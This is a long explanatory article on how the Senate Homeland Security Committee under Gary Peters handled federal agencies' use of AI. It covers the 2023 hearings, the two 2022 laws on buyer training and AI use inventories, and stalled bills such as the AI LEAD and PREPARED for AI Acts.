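# The Senate Homeland Security Committee and federal government AI use under Gary Peters

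## The committee's powers and Peters's AI hearings

Gary Peters, a Democrat, has represented Michigan in the United States Senate since 2015. From February 3, 2021 to January 3, 2025, he chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, the Senate's chief committee for oversight of the executive branch. In 2022, Congress enacted two of the committee's bills on how federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI). Under Peters, the committee also approved several stricter bills that never reached a final vote.

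The committee's jurisdiction largely explains why those laws deal with the government's own conduct. It covers public procurement (what agencies buy and on what terms), the federal civil service, government information and the organization of the executive branch. The committee oversees the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda direct how agencies operate, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's shared purchasing. It also receives reports from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

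General regulation of AI companies mostly belongs to other committees. Two committee members, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wanted an oversight body that would license new AI models. They pursued the idea through a Judiciary subcommittee, as Blumenthal explained at a Homeland Security hearing published as *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024).

### From a bill to an order

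A senator introduces a bill, and the Senate refers it to the committee with jurisdiction. At a meeting called a markup, the members amend the bill and vote on it. If a majority approves, the committee "reports" the bill to the full Senate, which does not have to take it up. The majority leader controls the schedule. Any senator can block a bill from passing quickly by unanimous consent, and ending debate on a contested bill takes 60 votes. The House must then pass the same text and the president must sign it. Bills lapse if they are unfinished when the two-year Congress ends.

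Narrow bills on agency management rarely get their own floor time, so their sponsors try to attach them to bills Congress will not let fail. The main one is the annual defense authorization act, which sets military policy and has passed every year for more than six decades. Peters was good at this. *Big idea*, a Politico profile (Bordelon, 2023), listed two of his AI measures that became law inside defense acts. One was on an annual Department of Homeland Security study of forged videos, and the other was the Advancing American AI Act, one of the two laws of 2022.

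Even then, a law of this kind seldom specifies what each agency must do. It usually gives OMB a task and a deadline. OMB drafts a memorandum, often after consulting agencies and the public, and its director sends it to the heads of departments. The memorandum sets out which official must act, by what date, and for which systems. OMB has leverage over agencies because it also prepares the president's budget. A later administration can replace the memorandum, but the new one must still satisfy the statute.

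The weakness of such laws is that agencies can be slow to carry them out. When Peters became chair, the AI in Government Act of 2020 already required OMB to write guidance on agencies' use of AI. Bordelon reported that OMB was only just getting around to the guidance more than two and a half years after the act became law. Peters openly criticized OMB for the delay and said he was willing to call agency leaders before the committee.

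### Why Peters started with the government

Peters became interested in AI through his work on self-driving cars. Several years earlier he had tried and failed to pass a bill supporting them, and the engineers he met told him that the self-driving car was AI's "moonshot". He turned to the government's own AI systems partly for tactical reasons. "You've got to start somewhere," he told Bordelon. In 2023 the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was promising a sweeping AI law whose contents were still undefined, and bills confined to federal agencies met less resistance.

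Peters (2023), in *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery*, said that commercial vendors had supplied over half of the AI tools in federal agencies, and that private industry had no standard way of evaluating AI systems for risk or trustworthiness. He reasoned that if the government wrote such standards into its purchases, vendors would apply them in the rest of their business. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who sat on the White House's AI advisory committee, likewise told Bordelon that the government would be among the largest buyers of AI, so its standards would matter well beyond federal agencies. Peters also thought Congress could first test ideas on agencies, such as a right of appeal against automated decisions, and then use what worked as a model for commercial AI.

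The market argument holds only if agencies write demanding terms and enforce them, and if vendors find it easier to change the product for everyone than to keep a separate version for the government. Christopher Padilla, who ran government affairs at IBM, doubted the first condition. He praised Peters's aim but compared federal procurement rules to the layers of an onion and called reform "very hard to do". The 2023 hearings produced much evidence on the first condition but very little on the second.

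### March and May 2023: harms, talent and who should be in charge

The series opened on March 8 with a hearing on AI's risks and opportunities. The transcript in the committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records a dispute over witnesses. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, standing in for Rand Paul as ranking member (the committee's senior minority-party senator), wanted the psychologist Jordan Peterson to testify by video. Peters replied that the request had arrived at 8 p.m. the previous Friday, and that every witness had to appear in person after an interview with staff. Johnson called this a pretext, read out Peterson's warnings about AI-assisted state surveillance, and announced that no Republicans would attend. Democrats and Kyrsten Sinema, an independent, questioned the three witnesses who testified.

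Peters asked what Congress should do to get the benefits of AI while protecting civil rights. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, cited a case from his own state, Michigan, where an automated system for unemployment insurance had wrongly classified up to 40,000 people's applications as fraudulent. People already short of money lost wages and savings, some went bankrupt, and the state eventually paid millions of dollars to victims. Givens asked for more disclosure from companies that build AI for high-risk settings. She also urged OMB to speed up its overdue guidance and the inventories in which agencies were to list their uses of AI.

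Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, described how a federal agency would buy an AI system carefully. The agency would first consult the people the system would affect. It would specify a single task, demand test results for that task before buying, and give the vendor personal data only under tight controls. Staff who knew the field would supervise the system in use, and the agency would re-evaluate it regularly.

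Peters also wanted Congress to write the same protections into law for private systems that affect people. One of his examples was a company's hiring software that had learned to reject women from the firm's past decisions. Rules for federal agencies would not help those applicants unless the rules spread to private employers, as Peters hoped they would.

Jason Matheny, president of the research organization RAND, spoke about national security and listed eight actions, ranging from tracking where powerful AI hardware goes to writing security, safety and privacy requirements into federal purchases. Federal purchasing fell within the committee's powers. He also advised caution about releasing large language models openly, because people could misuse them. Blumenthal, who was pressing for transparency in online platforms, replied that open release was one way to achieve transparency.

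The second hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2023), took place on May 16. Its five witnesses included Ho; Taka Ariga, GAO's chief data scientist; Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho Foundation; and Lynne Parker, a former White House AI official. Sawlani, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, noted that most attention that day was on a Judiciary subcommittee hearing where OpenAI's Sam Altman was testifying.

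They differed over what agencies needed first. Parker recommended that every agency name a chief AI officer, according to Akin's *Senate Homeland Security Hearing on AI in Government* (2023), while other witnesses and senators wanted to start by improving staff's basic understanding of AI. Ho said that bringing technical talent into the federal workforce was "the single biggest obstacle for effective regulation", MeriTalk reported. Parker's own former job illustrated that creating a post does not guarantee someone to fill it. She left as the first director of the National AI Initiative Office in August 2022, and the post was still empty nine months later, as Senator Maggie Hassan pointed out in an exchange that appears in Nashua Telegraph's *Hassan questions artificial intelligence leaders on the government's role* (2023).

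### September 2023: how to buy AI

The September 14 hearing covered government purchasing of AI, the issue to which Peters had committed the most. Its five witnesses included someone who had sold AI to the government and someone who had bought it.

Rayid Ghani, who teaches machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, said agencies often begin procurement before defining their problem or asking whether AI is the right tool for it. He had worked with police departments on systems meant to identify officers likely to use unjustified force. The purchasing documents required that the system stay online and that people be able to log in, but not that it reduce shootings. Ghani advised agencies to buy AI for specific uses, and he wanted common contract templates and a say for affected communities. He also proposed auditing in stages, starting with the values a system is meant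 to serve, then how the vendor built it, then how it changes officials' decisions, and finally its results for people.

Devaki Raj had co-founded CrowdAI, a small company that sold image-recognition software to the government. She testified mostly about how hard it is to tell whether such software works. In a search for remote airstrips of the kind drug traffickers in South America often use, one CrowdAI model found every airstrip, a perfect score by one measure, but it also flagged large numbers of dirt roads, which burdened the intelligence analysts it was supposed to help. Another model mapped wildfires well in the forests of northern California but needed retraining when the fires shifted to urban areas in the south. Raj concluded that contracts should pay for continued retraining, and that agencies should prepare their own test data before they invite bids, because selection panels otherwise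 have little to check vendors' claims against.

William Roberts had run acquisitions for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. His team involved ethics advisers, testers and end users in planning a purchase instead of consulting them at the end, and it asked bidders for a plan for following the Defense Department's principles for responsible AI. He thought the existing rules were better than their reputation. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs purchases by executive agencies, already allows modular contracting, or buying a system in successive pieces, but buyers underuse it. He asked Congress to give civilian agencies some of the flexible contracting powers that only the Pentagon had. He said "the tools are useless if you do not know how to use them", and he wanted above all to retrain the people who do the buying.

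Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created the ImageNet dataset, wanted vendors to disclose how they collect and label their data and what risks their systems carry. She added that a government unable to train its own AI experts would struggle to buy AI systems well.

These witnesses agreed on many points, and when Blumenthal asked, they said people should know when AI is making decisions about them. They agreed less on how far one set of rules could serve every agency. Hassan suggested a central program modeled on FedRAMP, through which GSA vets cloud services once for the whole government, and Roberts thought it would help. Ghani guessed that about 80 percent of the requirements could be standard. He said every agency can ask how a vendor built a system and for whom it fails, but the people who run a benefits program should decide whether it puts saving money ahead of improving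 lives. Raj was wary of writing standards apart from particular uses. When Peters asked how to keep the government's data secure, Roberts warned that overprotecting data had also killed projects.

Republicans raised the sharper doubts. Paul, who had invited the journalist Michael Shellenberger to testify about government pressure on social media companies, asked how contract terms could restrain agencies when the parties disagreed about what the First Amendment forbids. James Lankford of Oklahoma asked the panel for a concise definition of "responsible use." After a long pause, Raj spoke of equal protection for all Americans, and Li said the answer depended on the use. The lack of a clear definition was a problem for Peters's approach, because an agency cannot enforce an undefined contract term.

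Lankford also objected to placing an AI official in every agency, which Peters had proposed in a bill that summer. He said such an official's job would be to increase the use of AI, much as "a screwdriver representative" would look for more screws to turn. He preferred AI specialists within agencies' existing technology staff.

Peters closed by saying that each witness had emphasized how federal guardrails would shape AI across all industries. This was a generous summary. Li had said that federal buying could set norms for developers, and Roberts had called the government the largest buyer in the world, but nobody described a case in which federal contract terms had changed what a vendor sold to private customers. Raj's experience suggests, if anything, the opposite. If commercial models need government data and repeated retraining before agencies can rely on them, the government's versions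 will tend to diverge from those sold to everyone else. Testing and disclosure practices might spread to the private market more easily than the products themselves. But Roberts had seen that once a contract is signed, buyers concentrate on whether the tool works, and planning for its responsible use "sometimes takes a backseat".

### November 2023: philosophy, and back to purchasing

Peters, who has a master's degree in philosophy, had told Bordelon in July that he meant to bring in leading philosophers to discuss AI's effect on humanity. He did so on November 8, at the committee's hearing *The Philosophy of AI* (2023). The witnesses were Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh; Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; and Margaret Hu, a law professor at William & Mary. Adkins (2023) reported in *Senate Homeland Security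 Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* that they urged Congress to regulate AI and avoid repeating earlier failures to rein in powerful technologies.

Hu focused on law, saying that "either the law governs AI or AI governs the law", according to William & Mary's *W&M Professor Margaret Hu serves as expert witness on AI* (2023). Acemoglu wanted the government to steer the technology itself. He suggested a new federal agency that would lead AI development toward the interests of workers and citizens, much as the Pentagon's research agency DARPA had led earlier technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Hill Witnesses Call for Creation of Federal AI Agency*. The committee could debate the structure of a new agency, but other committees had authority over most of what regulating private AI would require.

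Peters soon returned to what his own committee could do. Nextgov's *Improving government capacity is key for AI deployment, experts tell Congress* (2024) reported that, at a January 2024 hearing on AI and public services, he counted five AI hearings in the previous year and named federal procurement as the next big focus. Later that year he and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have required agencies to assess and address the risks of AI systems they buy and use.

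## The two laws of 2022: training for buyers and public lists of AI uses

Congress had enacted two of the committee's AI bills before the hearings opened in March 2023. The AI Training Act provides AI training for federal buyers. The Advancing American AI Act is broader, with provisions on contract terms and pilot projects, but its most visible product is the public list of agencies' AI uses. Neither law bans any use of AI, and both leave most of the work to OMB.

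### The AI Training Act

Peters introduced the bill, S. 2551, in July 2021 with Rob Portman of Ohio, then the committee's ranking member. It passed as a standalone measure, which is unusual for a bill on agency management. The Senate approved it that December, the House followed in September 2022, and President Biden signed it on October 17, 2022. In statements quoted by MeriTalk (2022), Peters stressed the threat that misused AI could pose to people's rights. Portman wanted procurement staff to be able to tell "which AI systems are useful to the government and which are not."

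The Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act (2022) covers more than contracting officers. It requires OMB to provide training for executive agency staff responsible for procurement and contracting, program management, logistics or cost estimating, and for those who plan, develop, test or evaluate systems. Agency heads can add other employees. The law excludes the Defense Department, which employs most of the government's buyers, and the National Nuclear Security Administration.

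The training has six required topics:

- the science underlying AI and how it works
- the technological features of AI systems
- how AI can benefit the government
- its risks, including discrimination and risks to privacy
- ways to reduce those risks, including how to identify AI that is reliable, safe and trustworthy
- future trends, including those for national security and innovation

OMB had until October 17, 2023, to start the program and must provide it at least annually after that. It must update the material at least every two years and have a way to measure participation and collect feedback. The act expires on October 17, 2032, ten years after enactment.

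The act places all of these duties on OMB. It does not require contracting officers to attend the training or bar untrained ones from buying AI. OMB must be able to measure participation but does not have to publish the results. It could therefore comply by offering good courses that most buyers never take.

### Who took the training

The first training series finished about three weeks before the deadline. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI taught six sessions between September 18 and 28, 2023, and 4,842 federal employees attended at least one, according to GSA's *AICoP FY23 Report*. About a third of attendees held leadership roles, and 69 percent attended more than one session.

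In 2024, GSA and OMB expanded the series to 21 sessions in three tracks. George Washington University Law School helped run the acquisition track, which covered procurement basics, risk management and ethics. GSA reported in *Empowering responsible AI* (2024) that more than 12,000 people had registered by late September, 41 percent more than the year before. In a December post under the same title, GSA gave a final figure of more than 14,000, from nearly 200 government organizations. Buyers can also take a six-module online course, "AI Overview", through the Federal Acquisition Institute (FAI), which trains civilian agencies' procurement staff.

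More people registered for the training than attended. The 41 percent increase implies about 8,500 registrations in 2023, so a little over half of those who registered that year attended. At the same rate, about 8,000 people would have attended the 2024 series. Anyone with a .gov or .mil email address could register, and the totals do not separate buyers from everyone else.

Timothy Cooke, who runs the training company ASI Government, saw "little evidence as yet" that any significant portion of the acquisition workforce was getting such training. His October 2025 Nextgov commentary, *What federal buyers need to succeed with AI-enabled procurement*, compared 12,000 registrations with roughly 200,000 acquisition professionals. The comparison is unfair to the program because about 162,000 of those people work for the Defense Department, which the act excludes. Cooke also has a commercial interest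 because his company sells an online course on buying AI.

His conclusion is sounder than his arithmetic, though. Even if all 14,000 people who registered in 2024 were civilian buyers and attended, they would make up only 29 percent of the roughly 48,000 civilian acquisition professionals. The real share must have been lower, although the online course will have reached some of those who did not attend.

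GSA's more recent offerings seem less suited to buyers. *Mastering Agentic AI Systems*, a nine-week course on AI agents, began in July 2026. GSA expects participants to read technical material at the level of an intermediate software engineer. In mid-October 2026, the only upcoming event on GSA's *Events and training* page (2026) was a hackathon. The standing online course may satisfy the annual requirement, since the act lets OMB "otherwise provide" a program instead of building one.

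A House bill would change who runs the training and who gets it. Representatives Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, and Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, introduced the AI Training Extension Act of 2025 (H.R. 3775) that June. It was Mace's second attempt, as the headline of FedScoop's *Nancy Mace reintroduces federal AI training bill* indicates. The bill would:

- put GSA in charge, in coordination with OMB
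- bring in supervisors, managers and staff in data or technology jobs
- add the role of data, and the government's own rules on AI, to the curriculum
- let GSA fold the material into existing courses

Despite its name, the bill would not extend the program beyond 2032 or make attendance compulsory. It has not left the House Oversight Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI Training Extension Act of 2025*, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

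### The Advancing American AI Act

Peters's other bill, S. 1353, the Advancing American AI Act (2022), became law on December 23, 2022, as sections 7221 to 7228 of that year's defense authorization act. It imposes separate duties, several with their own deadlines and expiry dates.

The AI in Government Act of 2020 already required OMB to issue guidance to agencies. Section 7224 required OMB, when writing that guidance, to consider the recommendations of the National Security Commission on AI, the principles in a 2020 executive order, and the views of civil rights experts, academics and industry. OMB did not have to follow any of them. It issued the guidance in March 2024.

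The same section gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to issue its own policies on buying and using AI. The policies had to fully consider privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and the security of AI systems against misuse. The department's inspector general had to identify the training his staff needed to audit such systems.

**Contracts.** Within a year, OMB had to develop a way to ensure that AI contracts follow its guidance and protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Contracts also had to specify who owns the data that a contractor creates or handles for the government, and how to keep training data and algorithms safe from tampering. This part of the act is the closest to Peters's theory that the government could shape AI through its purchases. But Congress wrote no contract clauses and left OMB to decide how demanding the terms would be. OMB issued its memorandum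 on buying AI in September 2024, nine months after the deadline. The contract provisions expire on December 23, 2027.

**Pilots.** Section 7226 required OMB to pick four new AI uses that would link data held in separate systems, and to start piloting them within a year with commercially available technology. At least one had to involve supply chains or logistics, such as predicting demand for medical supplies. At least one other had to address a problem such as fraud, improper payments or repetitive analysis. Agencies had to evaluate the risks, plan for systems that did not work as designed, and use privacy-preserving techniques where feasible.

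OMB had until December 23, 2025 to turn each pilot into a working capability. GAO listed this requirement as still current in a September 2025 report, but the report was a catalog of requirements and GAO did not check whether OMB had met this one. OMB declined to meet with GAO's auditors. The act requires OMB to brief congressional committees on the pilots' results but not to publish them, so it is hard for anyone else to judge the program. Section 7226 expires on December 23, 2027.

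Section 7227 raised the ceiling on purchases of innovative commercial products from $10 million to $25 million and extended the purchasing authority to 2027. It also renewed Homeland Security's power to run prototype projects under flexible rules like the Pentagon's, but only until September 30, 2024.

The whole act exempts the intelligence agencies. The inventory section, 7225, also exempts the Defense Department.

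### What the inventory law added

Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, had already required agencies to inventory their current and planned AI uses, apart from classified and sensitive ones. The 2022 act wrote the requirement into statute, as GAO explained in a July 2025 report that Peters and Senator Edward Markey had requested. Under section 7225, OMB must make each agency keep an inventory, share it with other agencies and publish it, as far as is practicable and lawful. The act encourages OMB to create a central public directory but does not require one, and it does not specify what an entry must contain.

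The statute mainly made the inventory requirement more durable. A president can revoke an executive order alone, as Trump did with Biden's main AI order in January 2025, but repealing a statute takes an act of Congress. The inventories might well have survived that change of administration without the statute, because they began with Trump's own order, which he left in force.

The act allows agencies to withhold information to protect privacy, sensitive law enforcement work, national security and other protected matters. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set more detailed rules. Agencies need not list AI that forms part of a national security system. They can also leave out basic and applied research, unless its purpose is to build something for the agency's use or the AI already significantly influences decisions about individuals.

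Agencies must report other uses to OMB, but may remove them from the public version if the law allows, for instance under a Freedom of Information Act exemption. They must still publish whatever details they can. OMB barred agencies from withholding a use to prevent embarrassment or to conceal inefficiency or violations of law.

OMB also lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including transcribing meetings, drafting documents and generating code. An office that writes much of its software with AI may therefore add nothing to the count of individual uses, unless the agency judges that use "high-impact", the label for uses that need extra safeguards.

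### Why 2024 has two totals

The number of reported uses has risen fast, but the size of the increase depends on which total for 2024 one starts from.

| Inventory | Agencies listing uses | AI use cases | Flagged as higher-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21 | 710 | – |
| 2024, as of December 17, 2024 | 37 | 1,757 | 227 |
| 2024, as of January 23, 2025 | 41 | 2,133 | 351 |
| 2025, as of April 14, 2026 | 41 | 3,611 | 445 |

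The figure of 710 comes from FedScoop, which compared it with the first release for 2024. Agencies' 2024 lists were due on December 16, and the next day OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* listed 1,757 uses. OMB added more lists as they arrived, and five weeks later the inventory listed 2,133 uses.

The late additions included a disproportionate share of the uses that most needed scrutiny. The number of uses that OMB then called "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" rose by 124 between the two dates, so the December total left out about a third of them. The Justice Department reported exactly 124 such uses, which suggests that its list was among the late ones.

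Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* used the December total of 1,757 as its baseline. From that total, reported AI uses rose by 1,854 to 3,611, or about 105 percent. From the later total of 2,133, which includes agencies that reported late for 2024, they rose by 1,478, or about 69 percent. The 69 percent figure is better because the higher one treats the late agencies' AI uses as new in 2025.

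Government Executive also counted 56 submitting agencies, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found 41 that documented individual uses. Both figures can be right, because an agency that uses no AI must still report that to OMB.

Even 69 percent overstates the real growth. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had not greatly changed its use of AI. It had started to include research projects that it previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the total rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51 percent. Changes in reporting have also lowered totals. Officials at NASA and the Energy Department told GAO that a clarified definition of research had reduced theirs in 2024.

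The 2025 inventory's total also includes AI uses that are not in operation. Some are only planned, and agencies have already retired roughly 9 percent of those listed. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) put the number deployed or in pilots at 1,818, about half the total.

### Errors and gaps

In December 2023, GAO published an audit of the inventories for fiscal year 2022. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 uses, of which only about 200 were in operation. Five agencies gave full information on every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, and some did not state how far along a project was or whether the public could see the entry. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

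These lists predated the 2022 act, so the audit is evidence that agencies had carried out the executive order poorly. The early counts were also unstable, since OMB's consolidated list for the following year was much shorter, with 710 entries.

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies and told 15 of them to correct their inventories. The Department of Homeland Security responded with its 2023 list, but GAO still found gaps in it. GAO reported that by July 2025, three agencies had carried out a total of four recommendations and the other 16 had carried out none.

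FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* described early versions of the lists as "rife with inconsistency, delays, and sometimes even errors", but reported general improvement in 2024. GAO checked 11 agencies' lists for 2023 and 2024 and judged them reliable enough for a general overview. It found that total uses at those agencies had nearly doubled, from 571 to 1,110, while uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, had risen from 32 to 282.

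Tracking a particular system from year to year is still difficult. Brookings found that some entries lacked the identification numbers needed to do this. OMB's 2025 guidance contributed to the problem by letting agencies delete those numbers from the public lists.

### What a count leaves out

Use cases vary in scale and purpose, but each adds one to the total. In its *AI Inventory*, the Justice Department combines some entries when several of its components use the same commercial tool for the same purpose. One entry can therefore represent a chatbot open to thousands of employees, and another an experiment by a small team. The Department of Health and Human Services lists tools that search for grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programs, while NASA lists a research project.

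The inventories provide little evidence that the listed systems are beneficial. OMB asks agencies what benefits they expect from a system, but not what benefits it has delivered, how often it makes mistakes or how many people it affects. An increase in entries could therefore mean that services have improved or only that agencies have bought more systems.

The lists are more informative about risk, because agencies must say which uses are high-impact and answer questions about testing, monitoring and appeals for those that are fully deployed. The share of flagged uses fell from 16.5 percent in 2024 to 12.3 percent in 2025, but the Trump administration had changed the test, so the drop does not mean that federal AI became safer. Under Biden, the label covered AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome, whereas the new label covers AI that is the "principal basis" for one.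 Among the uses that Brookings could match across the two years, 32 lost their flag, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether a system meets the new test, because these systems often inform a human who then decides. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision at all.

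The most serious gap is in what agencies report about safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses agencies had deployed by 2025 lacked some of the required information about risk management. An agency that left an answer blank may still have done the test, but the public cannot tell. In *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) called the lack of transparency troubling because so many of the listed plans would hand sensitive government functions to AI. The inventories also leave out AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting initiative, used in its own work.

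### When the inventory duty ends

Section 7225 gave OMB 60 days from enactment on December 23, 2022 to start requiring inventories, and the duty then runs "continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years". The starting deadline was therefore February 21, 2023, and the duty ends on February 21, 2028 at the latest. GAO gives the starting deadline as February 23, which would move the end by two days. If agencies keep to their recent schedule, the lists they publish in January 2028 will be the last that the statute requires.

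GAO still listed the original five-year term for the inventory requirement in September 2025, and Congress does not appear to have extended it since. If the term ends in 2028, agencies would still have to compile annual inventories, because Executive Order 13960 and OMB's current memorandum, M-25-21, both require them. But a president could then end the requirement without an act of Congress.

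## The bills that stalled: chief AI officers and rules for buying AI

The 2022 laws let OMB decide most of what agencies had to do about AI. In 2023 and 2024, Peters introduced bills that would have put more of the requirements in statute, including who runs AI at each agency and what AI contracts must contain. None became law, but OMB imposed many of the same requirements by memorandum, first under Biden and then, with changes, under Trump.

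### The AI LEAD Act

Peters and John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment (AI LEAD) Act, S. 2293, in July 2023. It is unrelated to Senator Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act of 2025, a product liability bill that went to the Judiciary Committee.

The committee worked from a rewritten text, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* to S. 2293. It gave every agency 45 days to name a chief AI officer. The officer would promote AI, advise on budgets, write a plan for classifying risks, identify uses the agency should avoid, and check systems already in use for harm. At the 24 largest agencies, the officer had to rank above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary civil service pay scale.

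OMB's director would chair a council of the large agencies' chief AI officers. The council would share methods, check that agencies kept their inventories, and recommend limits on the AI the government buys. Each large agency would set up a board under its chief AI officer that could include the heads of technology, procurement, finance, privacy and civil rights. The bill's title refers to these as "governance boards", but the substitute renamed them "coordination boards".

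The first duty the bill listed for the officer was to promote AI use, so there was some basis for Lankford's complaint that September that such an official would go looking for things to do with AI. But the officer also had to look for harm, and the bill did not explain what should happen when the two duties conflicted.

The committee approved the bill 10 to 2 on July 26, 2023. Three Republicans, Mitt Romney, Rick Scott and Josh Hawley, voted for it, according to the chief clerk's record, *Business Meeting on July 19 and July 26, 2023* (Kilbride, 2023). Paul and Roger Marshall voted no. Paul said the bill seemed like a good idea "on the surface", but he did not want agencies to get new money for the posts, MeriTalk reported. His amendment to end the law after two years failed 5 to 10. Scott and Hawley supported the amendment, then voted for the bill without it.

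The substitute would have given OMB up to five years to issue a new directive on AI leadership, and the act would have expired 90 days after OMB did so. MeriTalk described the bill as expiring after five years, but it had no fixed end date. An OMB director who disliked the law could have ended it sooner by issuing the directive early, and the law would have stayed in effect if OMB never issued one.

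Peters filed the committee's written report on September 10, 2024, more than 13 months after the vote. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar that day, and Congress Docket lists no later action. OMB had ordered agencies to appoint chief AI officers more than five months before the report was filed.

### Two smaller bills

The AI Leadership Training Act, S. 1564, would have required the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, to train federal managers and supervisors in AI. The 2022 training law mainly covered people who buy or build AI systems, and this bill would have reached more of the people who decide whether to use them. Peters introduced it with Mike Braun, an Indiana Republican, on May 11, 2023. The committee filed its report on November 2, according to govinfo's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Leadership Training Act*.

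The Transparent Automated Governance Act, S. 1865, was the bill most relevant to the Michigan unemployment case that Givens had described at the first hearing. Peters, Braun and Lankford introduced it in June 2023. It would have required agencies, under guidance from OMB, to tell people when they were dealing with an automated system or when one was helping to make a critical decision about them. If the decision went against them, they could have appealed to a human, a right that Peters had wanted to test on agencies first.

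### One purchase under the PREPARED for AI Act

Peters's most ambitious AI bill was S. 4495, the PREPARED for AI Act, which he and Tillis introduced on June 11, 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* to S. 4495, which the committee adopted with a modification, sets out what a federal benefits agency would have to do if, for example, it wanted a tool that reads disability claims and marks those it predicts are ineligible.

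The agency could not buy any AI until it had a chief AI officer and, if it was one of the 24 largest, a governance board under its deputy secretary. The officer would then classify the tool using the agency's risk process. A use is high-risk if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that could substantially affect safety or that significantly affects, for example, a person's civil rights or access to government services. A tool that rejects claims by itself clearly qualifies, but one that only ranks claims for caseworkers might not. Friedler saw the same uncertainty in the test agencies use now. For a high-risk tool, the agency would publish its reasoning in its AI inventory.

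A high-risk classification triggers contract terms. The vendor must disclose the tool's intended purpose and risks. If the tool wrongly denies someone a benefit, agency staff must receive a notice, an explanation of the cause and the data directly connected to the error. The agency keeps its rights to government data, and the contract must protect that data from unauthorized use in training the vendor's commercial products. The vendor must keep non-public government data separate from all other data and follow the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

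The vendor also has to hand over documentation before the agency buys. It must cover:

- the types of data used in training, and whether any of it is licensed
- the safety, bias and fairness problems that the data may cause
- how the vendor evaluated the tool for its intended use
- how the vendor manages risks and protects data
- the tool's known limitations

The chief AI officer decides whether the documents are good enough. The agency may use them only to assess the tool and identify harms and security threats, which gives vendors' trade secrets some protection.

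Before using the tool, the agency must test it in a real-world setting, with safeguards for privacy and civil rights. It must decide how much humans will take part in decisions and how to give plain-language notice of the AI's role. Caseworkers must learn when to override the tool. The agency consults affected communities "if appropriate". Finally, it must determine whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

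This last step has a serious gap, because the text does not expressly forbid an agency to go ahead if it finds that the risks are greater and that it cannot reduce them. The agency "may decide to reevaluate" the use. The bill requires agencies to develop staff who can correct erroneous decisions, but it does not give the claimant a right of appeal. The Transparent Automated Governance Act would have provided that right.

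Once the tool is running, the chief AI officer must oversee continued testing, keep procedures for shutting it down, and review the safeguards at least once a year. If new information changes the risks, the agency has to decide whether to continue, pause or stop.

The agency's head, or a designated deputy, can waive the pre-deployment duties for a specific use, but not the contract terms. The official must find in writing, based on a risk assessment "conducted by a human", that compliance would increase the risks overall, unacceptably impede critical operations or harm national security. Congress and OMB receive the waiver within 15 days, and OMB reviews whether the agency granted it properly. After one year, the agency must comply or stop using the tool.

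The substitute also banned three uses outright, whatever their benefits:

- mapping a person's facial features to assign an emotion and potentially act on it
- acting against people after using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion, political opinion or sexual orientation, except for inferring age in child sexual abuse investigations
- scoring a person's trustworthiness or social standing from behavior or personality in ways that may lead to discrimination

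The rest of the bill was meant to make buying easier. One pilot would let agencies buy commercial technology in three phases: up to a year to show that an idea is viable, up to another year for a small-scale trial, and then full implementation. Agencies could drop weak vendors along the way. A second pilot would cover research and prototypes. Contracts could not exceed $25 million in the first pilot or $10 million in the second, and both pilots would expire five years after the necessary changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

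The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost $86 million over 2025–2029, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's written report on it, *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment (PREPARED)* (2024). The optional pilots account for $77 million of that, and policy work and reporting for the other $9 million. The estimate has no separate line for testing high-risk systems, so it is probably a poor guide to what the safeguards would have cost.

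### What the substitute weakened

The committee's report describes the substitute as focusing more narrowly on high-risk uses, coordinating rules across agencies and helping small businesses compete. The U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024), which includes the struck-out original text, shows that the changes also weakened the bill considerably.

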